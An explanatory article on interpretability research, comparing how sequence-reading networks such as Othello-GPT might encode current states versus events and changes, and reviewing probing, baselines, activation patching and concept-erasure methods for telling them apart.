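# Representing events and changes versus representing states in neural networks

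## States, events and changes in a network that reads a sequence

A neural network that reads a sequence, such as the moves of a board game or the sentences of a story, often has to respond to a world that changes as the sequence goes on. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, have often asked whether a network doing this kind of task encodes the current state of the world, such as which disc is on which square or which object is in which box. A network could instead encode what has just changed, or it could encode both. Each can often be derived from the other with a little extra information, so two networks with quite different internals can give identical answers.

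### Three boxes and four instructions

One example has three boxes, a key, a cup and a coin. At the start, the key is in Box 1, the cup is in Box 2 and the coin is outside the boxes. Four instructions follow.

| Step | Event | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Outside | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | key | cup | – | coin | – |
| 1 | Put the coin into Box 3 | key | cup | coin | – | coin: outside → Box 3 |
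| 2 | Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2 | – | cup, key | coin | – | key: Box 1 → Box 2 |
| 3 | Remove the cup from Box 2 | – | key | coin | cup | cup: Box 2 → outside |
| 4 | Remove the cup from Box 2 | – | key | coin | cup | none |

This is a smaller version of a test from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023), which used seven boxes and twelve instructions per text. Step 4 is an addition. The original test generates only possible instructions, whereas here an impossible instruction leaves everything where it is.

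The *state* s_t is the full list of where the objects are after step t. Three objects and four places allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states. The *event* a_t is the instruction at step t. A fixed rule f takes the old state and the event and gives the new state:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, a_t)

The *change* is the difference between s_{t−1} and s_t, which the table lists as an object with its old and new place. It can be empty, as at step 4. After the start, the text describes only events, so a reader has to work out each new state and change.

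Steps 3 and 4 have the same event, word for word, but different changes. A less contrived case comes from a harder version of Kim and Schuster's test, which includes instructions of the form "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2". That instruction moves the key if it comes after step 1, but moves nothing if it comes after step 2, because Box 1 is then empty. Different events can also make the same change. After step 1, "Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2" would have the same effect as moving the contents. Still, when an instruction is valid and names everything it affects, the event comes very close to a description of the change, so a researcher who finds "key, from Box 1, to Box 2" inside a network may have found little more than the words of the instruction.

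The starting state and all the changes since then determine the current state. Each object is where the last change involving it put it, or where it began if no change involved it. The current state alone does not determine the last change. Given only the state after step 3, the last change could have been the cup leaving Box 2, the coin arriving in Box 3 or the key arriving in Box 2. Each of the three objects could have come from any of three other places, which makes nine possible changes of a single object, and the step could also have changed nothing. Two successive states do determine the change between them, so a network that keeps the old state alongside the new one also holds the information about the change, even if it never uses the difference.

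A *transition map* is a rule that turns any starting state into a resulting state. The idea comes from automata theory, the mathematics of simple machines that step between states. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes such a machine as a set of states, a set of inputs and a transition function, which becomes a function from states to states once the input is fixed. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) defines the same object as the description of all the state updates that one input triggers, and includes the identity, which leaves every state unchanged, among the possible maps.

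A change records what an instruction did in the state that actually held, while a transition map gives the instruction's result for all 64 possible states. "Remove the cup from Box 2" therefore has the same map at step 3 and at step 4, although the changes differ. Maps can also be combined before the starting state is known. Suppose the instructions are "Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2" and then "Remove the key from Box 2". In the combined map, a key that began in Box 1, in Box 2 or outside ends outside, but a key that began in Box 3 stays there. The grouping doesn't affect the result, so one can combine steps 1 and 2, separately combine steps 3 and 4, and then combine the two results. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines whether networks that follow reshuffled objects work in this way.

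### What a network could store

Suppose the text breaks off at "Box 2 contains the", and the network correctly continues with "key". It could produce that answer in several ways. It might store the current state, update it after every instruction and read off the contents of Box 2. It might store the changes, each at the point in the text where it happened, and find the latest one for each object. It might store both, for instance by working out each change and then applying it to the old state. Or it might store only the events, more or less as they appear in the text, and leave all the reasoning until there is a question to answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models work in this last way or build up the state step by step.

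Training rewards correct continuations, however the network computes them. A network that keeps track of the current state can answer a question with little further computation, but it has to compute every update, including updates to boxes that no question will mention. Leaving the work until the end avoids those unnecessary updates but makes the last step harder. Determining which approach a given network uses requires examining its internals.

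### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens: words or pieces of words in a text, single moves in a game. Each token has a position, and at each position the network starts with a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Writing x for the vector at one position, a layer does this:

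m = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

new x = m + feed-forward(m)

Both parts add their outputs to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

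*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes left-to-right transformers, in which attention reaches only the current and earlier positions. At the end of instruction 2, the vectors can reflect the state after step 2 but cannot yet reflect instruction 3. Attention in each layer also reads only what those positions held after the layer below. A network that computes the state after step 1, uses it to compute the state after step 2, and so on therefore needs another layer for every event, and the number of layers is fixed. On a long enough text, a network that revises the state one event at a time runs out of layers within a single pass, which is a good reason to take the other arrangements seriously.

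(The word "update" causes some trouble here. Every layer updates the residual stream, but that is a step in the calculation at one position. It need not correspond to any change in the boxes.)

### Four ways of looking inside

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. To make a *linear probe*, researchers record activations for many texts, label each text with a property such as "the key is in Box 2", and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. If the probe is accurate on new texts, the activations contain the information. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

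A probe's weights form a vector, which defines a *direction* in the space of activations. If the network encodes the property along this direction, moving the activations along it strengthens or weakens the network's representation of "the key is in Box 2", so researchers can edit the property as well as read it. Sharkey and colleagues report good support for the view that networks encode some concepts as directions, but the stronger claim that they encode all concepts this way is false for some models.

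*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying activations from the first run into the second changes the output from "Paris" to "Rome", those activations carry the information that distinguishes the two inputs. The method does not detect information the inputs share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

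Probes and patches both start from a property that someone has already thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a small second network that reconstructs an activation vector as a sum of a few *features* from a very large set, and people or language models then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them. The reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues note that when researchers inserted a reconstruction with 16 million features into GPT-4, its language modelling fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

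The features can also be unstable. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym, searching for the most disruptive replacements, and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. In the worst layer of GPT-2, an early language model, only 27 percent of the features on either list appeared on both. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21 percent of the rewordings. Whatever the cause, a feature that seems to mean "something has just moved" is worth testing on paraphrases before anyone relies on it.

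### A sentence and its consequences

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), an early probing study, distinguished what a sentence describes from what follows from it. In its example, a chest contains only a key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key". That sentence doesn't mention the chest, but the chest is now empty, so a story in which the player then takes an apple out of it no longer makes sense. Earlier probing work had looked for the meaning of the sentence itself, that is, who picked up what. Li, Nye and Andreas also looked for the consequences for everything under discussion, including the chest. They used BART and T5, language models that are now outdated, and Kim and Schuster later considerably weakened the results, but the question has held up better than the results.

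They took their formal tools from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics in which a sentence revises what a listener takes to be the case. On this view, each sentence has a "context change potential", a transition map from one body of information to the next, which they mention in a footnote. They trained their probes to recover the resulting state and left open whether the models also encoded the change or the map.

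One of the two tests used seven beakers of coloured liquid and instructions to drain, pour or mix. The probe had to recover the final contents of a beaker from the activations at the words that first described it. This is possible because in the encoders of BART and T5, the activations at earlier words can include information from later ones. The probe was right for 75.5 percent of beakers with T5 and 75.0 percent with BART. It was right about all seven beakers in 14.3 percent of cases with T5 and 7.6 percent with BART. Assuming that nothing had changed gave the right answer for 62.7 percent of beakers, but never for all seven together.

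They also tried a form of patching. They took a text that left one beaker empty and replaced the activations for a second beaker with those from another text, in which the second beaker was drained. T5's next instruction was then consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.9 percent without the swap.

Kim and Schuster reanalyzed the beaker results by type of case. An instruction affects at most two beakers, so most of the contents the probe had to name had not changed from the start. In many other cases the beaker ended up empty, which can often be inferred from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held before. These two easy types made up 87.6 percent of the data. The probe scored 86.8 percent on them and 3.1 percent on the rest.

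The easy cases are those in which the transition map either leaves a beaker unchanged or empties it regardless of its contents. Neither requires a network to combine an old state with an event. The patching experiment has the same weakness, because the second beaker's instruction was always to drain it. The transplanted activations may have carried a trace of the word "drain", which is the event, rather than a record of the beaker's state.

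In the three-box example, a decoder can be right 75 percent of the time without detecting any change, simply by repeating the previous location, because only three of the twelve locations (three objects at four steps) differ from the step before. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) therefore scores steps where the true state changes separately from steps where it persists, using a test set of 168,648 object locations from 1,200 stories. It also counts how many changes a decoder predicts per 100 transitions, which reveals decoders that predict too many.

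## How to tell a representation of a change from a representation of the state

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to predict the change each instruction made from the activations at the end of that instruction, and the probe does well on new texts. Any of three explanations would fit this result. The network may have computed the change and stored it. It may have stored only the current state, which is enough to predict the change if certain states usually follow certain changes in the texts. Or the activations may hold little more than the words of the instruction, which usually make the change obvious.

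As the three-box example showed, neither the current state nor the event determines the change by itself. Each may still predict it well, and how well depends on the texts rather than on the network. The probe's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the state alone and the event alone would have scored. Four tests help to determine whether the probe reads a representation of the change or only of the state or the event. Two use examples in which the state does not predict the change, one compares the probe with a baseline computed from the input, and one edits the activations.

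### A tile with two sides

A tile has a dark side and a light side. At every step it flips with probability 0.2, whichever side is up, and after many steps both sides are equally likely. If it now shows light, either it showed dark and flipped, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or it showed light and stayed, with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The chance that it has just flipped is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The same calculation for dark also gives 0.2, so the current side carries no information about whether the tile has just flipped.

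A probe that reads only the current side can do no better here than answer "not flipped" every time. That answer is right 80 percent of the time, which is why accuracy is a poor score for rare changes. *F1* is stricter. It combines precision, the share of reported flips that are real, with recall, the share of real flips that the probe reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

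A probe that never reports a flip has a recall of 0, and its F1 counts as 0 too.

The example depends on the two sides being equally likely. If the tile shows light 90 percent of the time before the step, a tile that now shows dark has probably just flipped (the probability of dark with a flip is 0.18 and without one 0.08, which makes a flip 69 percent likely), while a tile that now shows light almost certainly has not. A probe that predicts a flip whenever it reads "dark" then has a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.78, even though the network has no record of any change.

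A network may also keep the tile's previous side, storing the previous and current sides as separate numbers, +1 for light and −1 for dark. The tile has flipped when the numbers differ. A linear probe, which applies a cut-off to a weighted sum, can use these two numbers to detect flips from light to dark or flips from dark to light, but a probe that detects both will also flag some tiles that did not flip. If a linear probe on the network's activations separates flipped tiles from unflipped ones, that is therefore evidence that the network has compared the two sides and not merely stored them.

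This protection disappears when changes go only one way. In the board game Othello, every flipped disc changes to the colour of the player who just moved. A linear probe can therefore find flips by adding "was the opponent's before" and "is the mover's now", even if the network only stores the old board alongside the new one.

### Holding one fixed while the other varies

The tile suggests a test, which is to compare steps that end in the *same state after different last changes*. In the three-box example, one text can arrive at "key in Box 2, coin in Box 3, cup outside" by taking out the cup, and another by putting in the coin. A probe that reads only the state has to give both texts the same answer. The instructions differ, though, so a probe that reads the words of the instruction passes. Steps 3 and 4 of the example make a harder pair. Both have the instruction "Remove the cup from Box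 2" and both leave the same state, but the cup moves only at step 3. (The repeated sentence is a clue in itself, so a good test set would also include texts where the cup left Box 2 much earlier and in other words.)

Real games and logs rarely contain such pairs, because a whole board almost never recurs. One can instead match on part of the state, such as who owns a square and how far the game has gone, and shuffle the labels within each matched group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar shuffle. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. Each probe is therefore compared with a control probe whose labels are shuffled among states at the same position.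 The comparison uses AUROC, the probability that a true case scores above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. To test for a representation of a change, one could shuffle the "flipped" and "not flipped" labels among squares with the same owner at the same move number.

The converse test keeps the change the same and varies the state. A researcher trains the probe for "key, from Box 1 to Box 2" on texts with the coin outside or in Box 3, then tests it on texts with the coin in Box 1 or Box 2. A probe that has learned a list of typical states fails this test. The researcher can also vary the wording. If Box 1 holds only the key, "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2" makes the same change as the instruction that names the key, and a probe that handles both is using more than the wording. Failure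 is harder to interpret than success, because a network might encode one change along different directions in different situations.

### Seventeen discs and three flips

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips every unbroken line of opposing discs between it and another of the player's discs. Suppose Black makes a move that flips 3 discs and then has 17. One of the 17 is the new disc, and 13 were already black.

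Flipped discs are always black now, so a detector that has only the current board might report all 17 black discs as flipped. Its precision is 3/17, or about 0.18, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 6/20 = 0.30. Reporting no flips would be right on 61 of the 64 squares, an accuracy of 95 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, gave F1 scores for their flipped-disc probe because flips are so rare.

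If a probe reaches an F1 of 0.95 on positions like this one, it is not just reporting every black disc, so the activations must contain some information about the flips beyond who owns each disc. That information need not be the flips themselves, because the current board and the last move nearly determine which discs flipped. Every flipped disc lies in an unbroken run of black discs that starts next to the new disc. The last disc in each run cannot have flipped, because flipped discs must have a disc that was already black beyond them. A detector can therefore follow the eight lines out from the new disc and report every disc in each run except the last. It never misses a flip, so if it reports five discs and three of them flipped, its precision is 3/5 and its F1 is 0.75.

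The position of the last move is the easiest part of the input to find because it is the final token. Even without the board, it narrows down which squares could have flipped, since at most 25 of the other 63 lie in line with it. A baseline for a flip probe is therefore far too easy to beat if it leaves out the last move. The baseline also needs a predictor that can follow lines across the board, which a weighted sum of board squares and move positions cannot do well.

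### What the input already gives away

The third test, a *baseline computed from the input alone*, asks how well one could do without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives the most direct example for Othello. Garg's *floor* is the score of a predictor trained on a chosen set of simple facts about the input, and the *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and a probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

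(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

Garg used Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that earlier researchers had trained to predict legal next moves from the list of moves so far. Garg tested the probes on all 64 squares at eight positions from each of 1,000 games of random legal play. Each probe classified squares either as black, white or empty, or as mine, theirs or empty from the point of view of the player about to move.

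Each of the three baselines added information to the one before. The first used only the move number and the square. The second added whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and how far it was from the latest move. The third added whether anyone had ever played on the square, which player, and how long ago, which is equivalent to showing the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. When classifying squares as black, white or empty, the best predictor scored 0.62, 0.66 and 0.80 with the three baselines, respectively, compared with 0.46 for always giving the most common answer.

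A separate comparison used linear probes throughout, one for each square, with the fullest baseline:

| Labels | Disc placement only | Activations only | Both together | Gain from adding activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white / empty | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.767 | −0.001 |
| Mine / theirs / empty | 0.808 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.180 |

With black/white labels, a linear probe of the activations has an accuracy of about 0.75 on a three-way question. This is weak evidence that the network represents the board, because a list of who put a disc where does slightly better (first column), and the probe adds nothing to it. The network holds the colours in some form, since a nonlinear probe reached 0.89. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is. As in the tile problem, the answer depends on whether two facts agree, which a weighted sum cannot express.

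With mine/theirs labels, the activations add 0.18 over the baseline. The flips are the only relevant information the baseline leaves out, so this gain must come from their effect. Because that effect accumulates over all the flips so far, the gain is strong evidence that the network keeps a record of the *state*, but it doesn't show that the network keeps a record of which discs flipped on the last move. A baseline for that question would need the latest move as well as the placements, and Nanda and colleagues reported none for their flip probe. Garg also points out that a baseline with a rough guess at the flips would score higher. Garg does not test whether the network uses what the probes read.

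The last two columns of the table come from the method introduced in *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). One probe gets the baseline alone, another gets the baseline joined to the activations, and the difference between their scores measures what the activations add. The first two columns compare a probe on the baseline with a probe on the activations alone, which can mislead. In the paper's example, the activations encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Most words have only one possible part of speech, so a probe on the activations scores lower than a probe on the word, even though the activations hold exactly the information the word lacks.

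The same thing could easily happen with changes. Suppose that predicting the change from the instruction alone is right at 90 percent of steps and wrong only when the instruction has no effect, as at step 4. Suppose also that the network stores only whether the last instruction had any effect. A probe given only that fact does badly because it can't identify which object moved. A probe given both the fact and the instruction scores 100 percent. If we only compared the first probe with the instruction alone, we would dismiss the one part of the change that the network had to work out.

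Conditional gains can also mislead, because they depend on how much there was to gain. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated studies, then moved them to data in which each study was noisier. The gain from the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The share of the headroom recovered stayed at 0.95, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the network's representation had got worse. Comparing a flip probe on openings with one on endgames requires the same correction, which is to divide each gain by its headroom.

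The same problem arises outside board games. Published probes on the chat model Llama-2-Chat predicted a user's age group from its activations with an accuracy of 0.98, and Garg got the same accuracy from counts of words and letter sequences in the conversation. For places around the world, predictions from the spelling of a place's name explained 61% of the variance in coordinates, while the published probes explained 88% to 91%, so in this case the activations clearly held more information than the text did.

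### Can a probe decode anything?

The moves in an Othello game determine every flip. If the activations preserve the moves, a large enough probe could learn the rules, replay the game and report every flip correctly, even if the network had not computed them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made the general objection that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that lose no information.

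One answer is to limit the probe and measure how much it can still learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that a probe could only succeed by memorising, and compared this with real part-of-speech labels on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, so the extra capacity mostly helped it memorise. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the random-label score to 80.6 but the real-label score only to 97.2. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

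Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues give a good reason for a limit of this kind, which may otherwise look arbitrary. In the information-theoretic sense, an encrypted document carries the same information about its topic as the plain text, but the plain text is far more useful because someone has already done the decrypting. Similarly, we want to know whether the network or the probe computed the flips. If a weighted sum of the network's activations can predict the flips and no equally simple predictor can get them from the moves, then the network did most of the computation.

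That still leaves open whether the network uses the result, which only an intervention can settle.

### Editing the change while the state stays put

The fourth test is to *edit one representation and check that the other stays the same*. For example, researchers could edit the network's activations at the end of step 3 so that they represent "nothing changed" instead of "the cup left Box 2". If the change has a separate representation, the network should still complete "Box 2 contains the" with "key", but any output that depends on the latest change should be different. The reverse edit puts the cup back in Box 2 without altering the representation of the change. Researchers can also swap more information at once, such as the whole history of one object.

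The check on the state belongs at the layer of the edit, because the state may properly change in later layers. A network that computes the new state from the old state and the change should arrive at a different state after an early edit to the change. It makes sense to try several layers, since the layer where a probe decodes a property best may not be the one where an edit has the most effect.

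*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) turns this check into two scores. *Completeness* is how fully an edit alters its target, and *selectivity* is how little it alters anything else. The researchers tested edits to the language model BERT on sentences containing phrases like "the boy with the keys", where the verb should agree with "boy". The edits were meant to alter the number of the subject, singular or plural, but not the number of the other noun. The researchers checked the results with separate probes, trained on new data in which the two numbers were independent, so that relying on one number would not help a probe predict the other.

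Every method traded completeness against selectivity. In the last layer, an edit that replaced singular with plural had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. An edit that used the same underlying classifiers to erase the number had scores of 0.33 and 0.78. Canby and colleagues suspect that erasing is itself the problem, because no English sentence has a subject without a number, so the edited activations correspond to no possible input. Changes are easier to edit in this respect because steps where nothing changes are ordinary, so an edit can replace a real change with "nothing changed" without leaving the value undefined.

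### When the two directions overlap

Selectivity is hard to achieve because the directions for two properties may not be perpendicular. For example, in a two-dimensional activation space, the change could have the direction (1, 0) and the state the direction (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the angle between these unit vectors is 0.6.

Setting the first coordinate to zero erases the change. An activation that holds one unit of state and no change, (0.6, 0.8), becomes (0, 0.8). If a later layer reads the state by projecting onto the state direction, it gets 0.6² + 0.8² = 1 before the edit and 0.8² = 0.64 after it. An edit meant to remove only the change therefore reduces this reading of the state by more than a third. Adding one unit of change also distorts the reading, raising it by 0.6. A later layer that reads only the second coordinate is unaffected by either edit, so the damage depends on the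 network's weights.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, give a general formula for the fraction of a feature's squared length that remains after another feature's direction is removed. It is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. They also measured the damage in 30 small networks that represent 16 features using 4 numbers, with two of the features pointing in exactly opposite directions. Removing one of the pair made it undetectable, as intended, but raised the error on the other from 0.020 to 0.046.

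A slanted projection can remove the change direction without altering the state direction. In the example, it sends (x, y) to (0.75y, y), which maps the change direction to zero and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. However, it also lengthens some vectors. The vector (0, 1), for instance, ends up with length 1.25. Samanta and colleagues prove that the largest factor by which a vector is lengthened is at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. This bound is 1.25 here and 3.2 at a cosine of 0.95. When the two directions lie along the same line, no linear edit can remove one and keep the other.

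Training a new probe for the state after the edit cannot detect the damage. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), which introduces a slanted projection for real data, proves that any two projections that erase the same directions lead a retrained linear classifier to the same predictions, as long as its training has no penalty on large weights. In the example, the plain erasure leaves (0, 0.8) and the slanted one leaves (0.6, 0.8), and a new probe adjusts its weights to whichever it gets. The network's later layers don't adjust, so the check has to use a probe trained before the edit or the network's own output.

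All this assumes that the direction for the change is right, but a probe may not find the right one. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use a correlated property even when the target's own features allow perfect accuracy, because doing so widens the gap between the two classes. Erasing the probe's direction then removes part of the correlated property and mixes the two properties. In Othello, every flipped disc belongs to the player who has just moved, so a probe trained on all 64 squares is likely to include ownership in its "flipped" direction. Training it only on that player's discs, the 3 that flipped and the 14 that did not, keeps ownership constant.

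Some methods avoid probes and search directly for a direction where patching produces the right output. These interventions need limits on capacity, just as probes do. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a search that can transform the activations in any reversible way, linear or not, can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such a search found a perfect match in untrained language models with random weights.

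Restricting the search to linear maps helps, but a patch can still make a network appear to use a record of a change or state that has no effect on its output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical network with one direction that records a fact but influences nothing, and another that drives the output. If the idle direction holds −1 for "not flipped" and +1 for "flipped", two runs that differ in the flip but agree along the driving direction have a difference of (2, 0). Patching along the diagonal halfway between the two directions transfers only the part of that difference that lies on the diagonal, which is (1, 1). This shifts the driving direction by 1, although the runs never differed there, so the output changes and the network appears to use its record of the flip.

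They found such false features in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and concluded that a successful intervention is necessary but not sufficient. A researcher can reduce the risk by fixing the direction from labelled activations before looking at any outputs. The probe's training data then has to separate the change from the state, or the probe may learn the same diagonal.

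## The Othello network that encodes which discs were just flipped

Othello begins with four discs on the centre squares, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps, and so flips, at least one opposing disc.

Suppose the squares in one row are, from left to right, empty, black, white, white, empty and empty. Black plays on the fifth square and flips the two white discs, so squares two to five are now black. White moves next and has no legal move in this row. Someone who remembered only who had placed each disc would still count the third square as white, and would think that White could play on the first square and trap the black disc on the second. Predicting legal moves therefore requires accounting for the flips.

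Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, the eight-layer network that Garg probed, to make such predictions. It has about 25 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 numbers at each position. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The lists don't include the board or the rules, and because the moves are random, the games involve no strategy. The network learned the task well. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), who detect illegal moves by how much the activations change at each step, found in *From States to Dynamics* that the network gives illegal moves a low probability for most of the game, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58.

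### Mine, yours and flipped

Because linear probes for black, white and empty do poorly on this network, its creators concluded that it encodes the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes reach 99.6 percent accuracy once the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead. (Some later studies, including Garg's, write "theirs" for "yours".)

The network also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's colour by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted false positives and false negatives. Errors averaged 0.10 with the edit, compared with 2.723 without it.

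For the flipped-disc experiment, they kept the set-up and changed the labels again. A square is labelled "flipped" if the latest move turned over its disc, and "not flipped" otherwise. The disc just placed and any disc last flipped one move earlier therefore count as "not flipped".

| Probed layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped discs (F1, %) | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
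| Mine / yours / empty (accuracy, %) | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

The two scores rise together, but F1 and accuracy are different scales, so the table can't show whether the flips become readable before the board does. One might expect that order if the network first worked out the flips and then applied them to the board.

Nanda and colleagues also subtracted the "flipped" direction for the square of a disc that had just flipped, then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. In the example row, undoing the flip on the fourth square would make that disc white again, so White could play on the first square or the sixth. The edited network made 0.486 errors on average, compared with 1.686 with no edit. The lists of predicted and legal moves have the same length, so every wrong square counts twice, and 0.486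 errors is roughly one wrong square in every four boards.

### Does the edit work through the board?

A disc that has just flipped is always "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Subtracting the "flipped" direction succeeds if the network then predicts moves as though the disc were "mine". The ordinary board edit produces the same result by pushing the activations from "yours" towards "mine". If the "flipped" direction points partly along the "yours" direction, subtracting it is a weaker version of the board edit, and it could work even if the network didn't use a record of the flip.

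A modest overlap could be enough if the edit is large. The board edits went into every layer, and the flipped-disc test was a modified version of that experiment. An edit that reaches the late layers can alter the colours after the network has computed them. Editing only the early layers would be more informative, but Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when the board edits covered enough layers.

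No one appears to have published a figure for the overlap between the "flipped" and "yours" directions. In *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, Maar (2025) made "flipped" perpendicular to "yours" before one of his measurements, which suggests that the two were not already perpendicular, but he does not report the cosine between them. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of individual neurons with both directions, but not the directions with each other.

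Singh and colleagues ran one experiment that bears indirectly on the question. They trained a board probe for each square at the end of layer 5, erased the plane in which it separates mine, yours and empty, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 percent to 33 percent, which is chance for three answers. Every flipped disc is "yours", so the new probe could have used an accurate record of the flips if one had survived outside that plane. In a position where 3 of the opponent's 17 discs have just flipped, and with the three answers made equally common, that would have raised accuracy to about 39 percent. The result seems to suggest that "flipped" lies mostly within the board directions. However, 33 percent is suspiciously low. Whether a square is empty can also be predicted from how full the rest of the board is, and erasing one square's directions should have left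 most of that information in place, so something may have gone wrong in the retraining.

A simple control that would help more is to subtract "flipped" at the second square of the example row, where the black disc is "yours" but did not flip. If this also makes the network treat the disc as White's, the original edit probably works through the board direction. A researcher could also repeat the original edit with the part along "yours" removed and see whether the error rate still falls.

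### Sixty moves and eight layers

Nanda and colleagues were puzzled by their result for a different reason. A step-by-step computation would apply the flips after each move, but a transformer would need 60 layers to process the longest games this way. They called the flips an unexpected encoding and a hint about how the network computes the rest of the board.

Updating a 6 × 6 board step by step would take 31 layers, but Wong (2025), in *othello gpt 1*, trained an eight-layer network on that board and found that about five were enough. Singh and colleagues report that *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, though they grow stronger with depth.

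Wong also trained probes for the captured discs and for the previous board, and could read the previous board almost as well as the current one. The old state, the change and the new state are all the parts of an update, but they are not independent. Because flips go only one way, a linear probe can find them in a network that stores only the old and new boards. A linear probe can likewise recover the old board from the new board and the flips.

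Maar's work suggests how the old board might reach the current position, and what a record of the flips might be for. Most attention heads in Othello-GPT attend either only to moves an even number of steps back or only to moves an odd number of steps back, which separates the two players' moves. The latest move and those an even number of steps before it were made by the opponent of the player about to move, and the rest by the player about to move. A disc that flipped on one of that player's own moves became "mine", and it still is unless it has flipped again since. A head that attends only to these moves can therefore turn "flipped" at the earlier position into "mine" at the current one, and a head that attends only to the opponent's moves can turn it into "yours".

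Maar gives an example from the nineteenth position of one game. Before the attention step in layer 1, the probe reads square D3 as "yours". The attention step changes this to "mine", mostly because of position 16, where the activations already encoded that D3 had flipped. The feed-forward step in the same layer then writes "D3 is flipped" and "D3 is yours", because the latest move has captured the disc again. The old colour and the new flip both appear within a single layer, before the network has finished computing the boards in between.

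Maar tested how much of the heads' behaviour this explains by keeping only the "flipped", "mine" and "yours" directions and the average activation in their input. Over 64,000 games, the colours the heads then wrote matched their normal output for 81.8 percent of occupied squares. With the "flipped" direction alone, agreement was 76.8 percent. The account is therefore a rough approximation, as Maar says, and it does not show whether the predicted moves depend on what the heads write.

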